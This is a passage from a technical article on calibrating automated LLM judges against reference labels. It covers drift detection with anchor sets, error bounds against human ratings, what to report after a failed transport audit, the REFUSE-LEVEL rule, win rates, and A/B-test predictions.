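Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, and any change came after the first 300. The usual alternative, a rolling test run at the 5% level after every re-scored anchor, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. Another standard method, with its threshold set on separate unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected only 8% of version changes.

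For the version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most qualities slightly higher. The anchor test detected this in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, a set of summaries. Li's comparison with other tests lists the HelpSteer2 figure as 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors, and with 50 anchors and one re-score per 20 answers, the test detected only 4 of 60 changes.

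The method never attributed the change to the product in these runs, but this was partly guaranteed because the product test detects only falling scores and the new labeller was more lenient. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores. On HelpSteer2, the method correctly attributed 110 of 120 prompt changes to the labeller. That fell to 91 when the waiting period was 50 answers instead of 300.

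In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. Li counts "labeller changed" as the correct verdict there, because a changed labeller makes the product alarm unreliable. So 53 of the 110 correct verdicts came from runs with a real product problem that wasn't part of the verdict. After a "labeller changed" verdict, the team still has to restore or recalibrate the labeller and test the product again. Even with an unchanged labeller, the method identified only 41 of 60 product regressions on HelpSteer2.

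The setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong model score every answer. The human ratings can also become outdated if the team's standards change, and a change that affects only one topic is harder to detect because the test pools all topics.

An anchor set reveals changes in the labeller, but not errors it always had. If the labeller has always overrated polished answers, that error is part of the starting gap. A new model may also write in a style that none of the anchors has. A team can re-score its anchors before each transport audit to check that the labeller hasn't changed, but it needs human ratings of the new model's answers to find errors that the judge and labeller share.

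### Bounding the error against human ratings

The average difference between human ratings and calibrated scores has two parts:

E[H] − E[f(S)] = (E[H] − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − E[f(S)])

The first part is the difference between the human ratings and the labeller's scores. The second is the audit's mean residual. The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes, so

judge's error against humans ≤ judge's error against the labeller + labeller's error against humans

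If an audit limits the first error on the right to 0.03 and a human check limits the second to 0.05, the estimated level is within 0.08 of the average human rating. If both limits come from 97.5% confidence intervals, the combined limit holds with at least 95% confidence. In the earlier example of polished style, the two errors are 0 and 0.10, so the bound equals the actual error.

When the directions of the differences are known, adding them with their signs gives a more precise answer. For example, if the labeller's average is 0.03 above the calibrated estimate and the human average is 0.05 below the labeller's, the human average is 0.02 below the estimate.

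The cheap judge's error against the labeller and the labeller's error against humans must be measured on the same model's answers. A study showing that GPT-5 agrees with experts about older models' answers doesn't establish that it agrees with them about a new model's, because the labeller's agreement with humans can fail to carry over just as the cheap judge's calibration can.

A team with human ratings of the new model's answers could also use them to audit the cheap judge directly. The two-step approach is useful if the labeller tracks human ratings more closely than the judge does, because the team then needs fewer human ratings. Suppose the differences from the average human rating have a standard deviation of 0.15 for the labeller and 0.20 for the calibrated judge. If the team could observe that average for each answer, it would need about 71 rated answers to have an 80% chance of detecting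 an error of 0.05 in the labeller, and 125 for the judge. The two-step approach also requires many labels from the strong model, but those are cheap.

### When human raters disagree

The team usually has only one or two ratings per answer, and raters disagree. If an individual rating typically differs from the average rater's by 0.20, the numbers in the previous example rise to 196 for the labeller and 251 for the judge. The labeller's advantage shrinks from 43% to 22%, because most of the remaining variation comes from the raters.

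Random disagreement averages out over enough answers. Rating more answers once each is a more efficient way to estimate a model's level than rating fewer answers several times. With two ratings per answer, the labeller check would need about 133 answers but 267 ratings, compared with 196 ratings at one per answer. The team still needs several ratings on some answers to measure how much its raters disagree.

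Yang and colleagues report two cases that show why the amount of disagreement between human raters matters. On PandaLM, people agreed with a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge reached 0.75, so the judge clearly had room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, a set of graded technical answers, the human figure was 0.56 and the best judge reached 0.62. Noise in individual human ratings can lower the human figure, so the higher score doesn't make the judge better than a person. But much of the judge's remaining disagreement may come from noise in the ratings rather than from the judge.

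The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the judge. On the essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, 47% of the average ratings fell halfway between two levels. When the researchers rounded these up, Decider's scores were 0.46 levels too low on average. The scores were 0.23 levels too low without rounding, and the error was almost zero with rounding down. The answers, ratings and judge's verdicts were the same in all three calculations.

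More ratings don't remove systematic differences between groups of raters. If two equally qualified panels would rate a model 0.60 and 0.64 on average, collecting more ratings from the first panel only makes the 0.60 more precise. A judge whose error is at most 0.08 against the first panel could be off by up to 0.12 against the second, so the 0.08 bound applies only to the panel, instructions and rule for combining ratings that the team used.

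## What can be reported after a failed audit

After a failed audit, a team should not report the new model's calibrated score as its level. It could instead label every answer, recalibrate on the new model, add the estimated mean residual, give bounds, report only a comparison with another model, or report nothing. A comparison with the baseline contains the whole error that made the audit fail, even though it makes no claim about either model's level.

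### Estimating the level again

In the invented example, the new model's calibrated scores average 0.77 and its reference labels average 0.65. The team fitted its calibration map on 250 baseline labels, scored 5,000 of the new model's answers and audited 100 of them. The standard deviation is 0.25 for the new model's labels and 0.2 for its residuals.

| Method | Labels from the new model | Estimated level | 95% interval |
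|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old map | 0 | 0.77 | 0.745 to 0.795 |
| Average the audit labels | 100 | 0.65 | 0.601 to 0.699 |
| Add the mean residual to the calibrated average | 100 | 0.65 | 0.610 to 0.690 |
| Label every answer | 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.643 to 0.657 |

When a model fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan suggest relying on reference labels alone. These can come from a random sample of the answers, so labelling every answer is rarely necessary. With 500 labels and no judge, the interval would extend about 0.02 either side of the estimate.

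The judge remains useful after failing the audit. The audit showed that the judge's average error had changed, but its scores can still separate the new model's better answers from its worse ones. Without the judge, the team would need about 156 labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

Landesberg and Narayan call adding the mean residual an intercept correction, because it moves the whole map up or down without changing its shape. Since the correction fixes only the mean, they recommend refusing to report a level by default, and they prefer to recalibrate on the new model where possible. A team that wants only an average and has a random sample of labels doesn't need to be this strict, because the estimator Landesberg and Narayan recommend adds the same residual term.

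Their preference for recalibration makes more sense if the team will use the map again on other prompts. Suppose the judge gives the new model's answers either a low or a high score, and half the answers get each:

| | Low scores | High scores | Average now | Average if 80% score low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old map | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Old map with 0.12 subtracted | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
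| New model's average label | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The intercept correction gives the right average on the current prompts, but it would be 0.05 too high on harder prompts where 80% of the answers score low. A map fitted on the new model's labels would be right on both sets of prompts, apart from sampling error. That error can be large, because each part of the curve depends on only some of the labels. *CJE* needs labels on at least four prompts to fit a map, and its introduction gives ten as the practical minimum.

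A team that corrects its estimate only after a failed audit will tend to correct it too much. Suppose the true mean residual is −0.05 and the audit uses 50 labels, with the same standard deviation of 0.2. The audit fails only when the sample mean is more than about 0.055 from zero, so nearly every sample that fails overstates the error. The mean residual in failing samples averages about −0.076, so the corrected level is 0.026 too low on average. The team can avoid this by deciding in advance to correct every model's estimate, or by buying fresh labels after a failure and using only those for the correction. The problem is negligible when the error is as large as −0.12 and the audit uses 100 labels, because almost every sample would fail the audit.

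### Bounds without more labels

If the audit failed because some scores fall outside the labelled range, the team can calculate the lowest and highest levels possible given the missing labels. Suppose 8% of the new model's answers score above every labelled answer, and the calibrated average of the other 92% is 0.60. The 92% contribute 0.92 × 0.60 = 0.552 to the level. If labels run from 0 to 1, the remaining 8% contribute between 0 and 0.08, so the level is between 0.55 and 0.63.

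These bounds can be narrowed by assuming that higher scores never mean worse answers on average. If the map ends at 0.70, the remaining answers then contribute at least 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.056, and the level is between 0.61 and 0.63. But the assumption is least safe for these high scores, because a model that has learned to exploit the judge could get very high scores for poor answers.

Neither calculation works after a failed transport audit, because both assume that the map is right inside the labelled range. The audit gives a better bound. If the 95% interval for the mean residual runs from −0.16 to −0.08, adding its ends to 0.77 gives a level between 0.61 and 0.69, about the same as the interval for the corrected estimate. A team with no labels from the new model can only use residuals from audits of similar models. If those ranged from −0.05 to +0.03, the bounds would be 0.72 to 0.80, which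 exclude the example's true level of 0.65.

### The REFUSE-LEVEL rule

REFUSE-LEVEL is Landesberg and Narayan's name for a flag that tells the team to withhold a model's level. When the flag is on, their procedure has four steps:

- grey out the level estimate;
- show how many scores fall outside the labelled range and how flat the map is at its ends;
- report only rankings, with conservative intervals for the differences;
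- collect labels in the score range that lacks them.

Their descriptions of what turns the flag on do not agree:

| Where the rule appears | What turns the flag on |
|---|---|
| Main results | a failed transport audit |
| Discussion of limitations | scores outside the labelled range, or a bias that the team cannot bound |
| Pseudocode in the appendix | more than 5% of scores outside the range and a map that is nearly flat at its ends |
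| Current software | scores outside the labelled range |

For example, GPT-4o mini failed the audit in the code experiment with a mean residual of −0.065, but a team that followed the pseudocode would still publish the model's calibrated pass rate unless its scores also fell outside the range. The current version of *CJE* gives audit verdicts separately from the REFUSE-LEVEL badge, so a model can fail the audit without getting the badge. A team should check both the verdict and the badge before it reports a level.

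The instruction to report rankings is also too permissive when scores fall outside the range. In the example with bounds of 0.55 and 0.63, the flat map gives the new model a level of 0.608. If another model's level is known to be 0.60, the new model ranks ahead, but the bounds allow either order. A ranking is safe only if the two models' bounds don't overlap.

### Why a comparison can inherit the error

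When one map converts both models' scores,

true difference = calibrated difference + first model's mean residual − second model's mean residual

The baseline's mean residual is zero, so it can't cancel the new model's error. If the new model's level is 0.12 too high, its lead over the baseline is also 0.12 too high.

The order can still be right. It depends on the direction of the error and on whether the error is larger than the calibrated lead, as in these three invented comparisons with a baseline:

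| | Calibrated lead of the new model | Mean residual | True lead | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error smaller than the lead | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.08 | right |
| Error larger than the lead | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 | reversed |
| Error in the opposite direction | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.09 | right |

The team needs an estimate of the mean residual to know which case applies and whether the ranking is right. Once it has that estimate, it can correct the difference directly, so it has little reason to publish an uncorrected ranking.

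Comparing two new models with each other is more promising. Suppose both pad their answers, and the map overrates each by 0.12. Both fail the audit and look better against the baseline than they are, but the estimated difference between them is correct. The team can test whether the errors cancel by labelling both models' answers to the same prompts and checking whether the difference between their residuals averages zero. With 100 prompts and a residual standard deviation of 0.2 for each model, that average has a standard error of 0.028 if the residuals are unrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.5, because the judge misjudges both answers to some prompts, the standard error falls to 0.020.

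For pass/fail judges, Schultzberg bounds how much of the measured difference between two versions comes from the judge treating them differently. That amount can't exceed the larger of two changes between the versions: the change in the share of good answers the judge passes and the change in the share of bad answers it fails. Auditors can use labelled samples from both versions to estimate how large these changes might be.

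Suppose the judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers and fails 95% of its bad ones, and neither share changes by more than 3 percentage points on the new version. If the measured improvement is 5 points, correcting for the largest possible distortion gives a range of 2 to 8 points. Dividing by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 gives a true improvement between 2.4 and 9.4 points. A measured improvement of 2 points would not show which version is better, however many answers the judge scored, because the distortion could be as large as 3 points.

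### The rank of the unhelpful model

Landesberg and Narayan defend ranking their deliberately unhelpful model last by citing a corrected value of about 0.48 for it, against about 0.75 for the others. The 0.48 looks more like the estimate before the −0.31 correction.

Data the developers released with their software support this reading, which puts the unhelpful model's true level at about 0.17. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed this sample, which includes GPT-5 labels for the baseline's and the unhelpful model's answers to the same 20 prompts. The baseline's labels were higher by 0.645 on average. The gap should be about 0.27 if the unhelpful model's level were 0.48, and about 0.58 if it were 0.17. Twenty prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but the observed gap is far closer to 0.58.

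The model ranks last with or without the correction because its true gap of 0.58 is larger than the error of 0.31. The same error would have reversed any true gap smaller than 0.31, such as those among the other four models, which were all near 0.75.

The audit of GPT-4o mini, an ordinary model, failed on code. A team that withheld the levels and published only the comparison with the baseline would have reported a tie, although the model's true pass rate was 6.5 percentage points lower.

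The rule in the paper's appendix is stricter than the one in its main text. Under the appendix's rule, rankings may still be valid among models that all pass the audit, but this doesn't support ranking a model that failed. The stricter rule is the better default. The unhelpful model's last place is reliable because GPT-5 labelled its answers and the researchers could measure the error.

### Ranking without an audit

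Landesberg and Narayan say that a team can defer the audit for exploratory work or when it only wants a ranking. They also warn that rankings can reverse if the calibration error differs between models, and they recommend an audit when the differences between models are small. A team choosing between two versions of a product usually faces small differences, so it can rarely defer the audit if the ranking would affect its decision.

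The later software, *CJE*, adds a warning when a comparison involves a model with borrowed calibration: "the true difference can have either sign".

Sood's reanalysis compares the baseline with an ordinary model, the version with the new system prompt. On 15 prompts with labels for both models, the judge scored the baseline 0.007 higher than the new version, while GPT-5 scored it 0.087 lower. These scores are uncalibrated, and the sample is too small to establish which model is better. But the new version had passed the transport audit in the main experiment, so even a model that passes can be hard to rank with this judge.

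### How much error would change the conclusion

In the synthetic example from *CJE*, the candidate leads by 0.038 (interval −0.027 to +0.102), and a calibration error of the same size would erase that lead. The software's term for this error is "net calibration shift", because only the difference between the two models' mean residuals affects the lead. If both mean residuals were −0.10, the lead would still be 0.038.

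A net shift also moves both ends of the interval by the same amount, so the whole interval would be above zero only if the shift were greater than +0.027, and below zero only if it were less than −0.102. For any shift between these values, the data don't determine the order.

A team can also ask how much error would reduce the lead to the smallest gain worth having. If changing systems is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 0.02, a shift of −0.018 is enough to remove the reason to change. The software accepts such a margin, called a sensitivity margin, in the units of the labels, such as $5 in one example where the outcome is measured in dollars. The team should choose the margin before looking at the results.

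The team needs labels to estimate how likely an error of that size is, because the sensitivity figure doesn't show this. Suppose the team audits 50 of the candidate's answers and finds a mean residual of −0.06, with a standard error of 0.028, so the audit fails. The corrected difference is 0.038 − 0.06 = −0.022. If the sampling errors in the two figures are independent, the interval for the corrected difference runs from about −0.11 to +0.06. The candidate no longer leads, but the interval includes zero, so the team should report that the order is unknown.

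### Win rates

A team could ask how often one model beats another instead of how much better it is on average. Sood proposes estimating this win rate with a calibrated judge. For each prompt, the reference label is 1 if model A's answer is better, 0 if model B's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, subtract the judge's score for B's answer from its score for A's.
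2. On a labelled sample, fit a map from that margin to A's chance of winning.
3. Apply the map to every prompt and average the results.

Sood suggests using an S-shaped curve to convert the margin between two answers' scores into the chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, with equal scores giving 50%. The curve fitted to the released Arena data gives a 60% chance at a margin of 0.10. If the judge compares the two answers directly, its preference replaces the margin.

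The argument for this method is that the judge may be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In the released data, the judge gave 61% of 480 labelled baseline answers the same score, 0.85, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. When Sood paired these answers, GPT-5 agreed with the judge's preference in 73.6% of the pairs where the judge had one. Most of those pairs combined answers to different prompts, so they don't directly test a choice between two models.

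The judge's results look better in a smaller test of 49 same-prompt pairs, mostly because of pairs that involved the unhelpful model. The judge gave equal scores in 47% of the 49 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 in 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). Eighteen of those 26 involved the unhelpful model, and the judge got all 18 right. The other eight involved the baseline's reseeded copy or the version with a new prompt, and the judge got four right. Eight pairs are too few to measure its accuracy, but they provide no evidence that it can choose between similar models.

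Win rates also need a form of transport, because the chance of winning at a given margin must be right, on average, for the two models being compared. Suppose models A and B are equally good and each wins half the time, but A pads its answers and the judge scores every one of them 0.10 too high. If the two answers to a prompt are often close in true quality, the judge will prefer A's answer too often and A's estimated win rate will rise above 50%. Sood's curve can't correct this, because it treats the two models symmetrically. He acknowledges that calibration helps only if the relationship between the judge and the reference labels is stable enough to carry over.

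A team can audit a win rate the same way it audits a level, by labelling random pairs of answers from the two models and averaging the label minus the predicted chance of winning. This audit can pass even if the audit of the level failed, for instance if the judge exaggerates the size of differences but usually gets their direction right. However, a higher win rate doesn't imply a higher average score. If model A beats model B by 0.05 on 60% of prompts and loses by 0.20 on the other 40%, A's average is 0.05 lower. Sood advises against using win rates for decisions that depend on an absolute level, such as a safety threshold.

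### When the outcome is user behaviour

A judge can also correctly identify the direction of a difference but badly misestimate its size. In the Upworthy study of simulated A/B tests, GPT-4o mini's raw click predictions recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people. At that rate, a true gain of 1.0 percentage point would appear as 0.39 points, and a team that required a gain of at least 0.5 points would wrongly reject the change. Calibration to a baseline can understate gains in the same way.

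A team whose first calibration fails may succeed with a better one. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, Spotify's report on its own research, found that a straight-line calibration left the estimate 3.8 standard errors from the human result on tests not used for fitting. Two more flexible tree-based methods, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, came within sampling error of the human result. A team that tries several methods should check its final choice on new labels, because one may pass by luck.

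The Upworthy researchers had thousands of past experiments of the same type, which few product teams have. The team also couldn't just divide the next result by 0.39, because that figure is an average for one model's predictions about headlines. Spotify recommends using model predictions to filter out weak ideas before an experiment or to reduce noise in the experiment, but not to replace it.

Schultzberg gives a formal rule for deciding when to make no claim. He uses past changes to estimate how well judge scores predict the effect on users, then uses that estimate to decide whether to ship each new change, drop it or run an A/B test. He applied the rule to the ratings of headline clarity, with a limit of 10% on the risk that a shipped change would fail to raise clicks. A change would have shipped only if its rating rose by 134 points, but the largest possible rise was 100. All 183 headline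 changes therefore went to an A/B test.

### Wording for a report

A report after a failed audit should give the size of the error, withdraw any ranking that depended on the old map, and separate corrected results from the original ones. For the model with a calibrated average of 0.77, assuming that experts supplied the labels, the team could write:

> Model B's average expert rating was 0.07 lower than model A's on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval: 0.02 to 0.12 lower). We estimate model B's average at 0.65 (0.61 to 0.69) and model A's at 0.72 (0.69 to 0.75). Our automated judge, calibrated on 250 of model A's answers, originally estimated model B's average at 0.77, above model A's. We audited 100 randomly chosen answers from model B and found that this estimate was 0.12 too high (0.08 to 0.16). We have withdrawn the estimate and the ranking. The results above use the audit labels to correct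 model B's average. They apply to [source and dates of the prompts], as rated by [the panel and its instructions]. The correction applies to the overall average, so we make no claims about individual topics or answers.

If the corrected interval includes zero, as it does for the candidate that *CJE* first put 0.038 ahead, the report should not name a winner:

> The judge's calibration failed our audit on the candidate. After correction, the candidate's average is 0.02 lower than the production system's (95% interval: 0.11 lower to 0.06 higher). We cannot tell from these data which system is better, so we are not ranking them.
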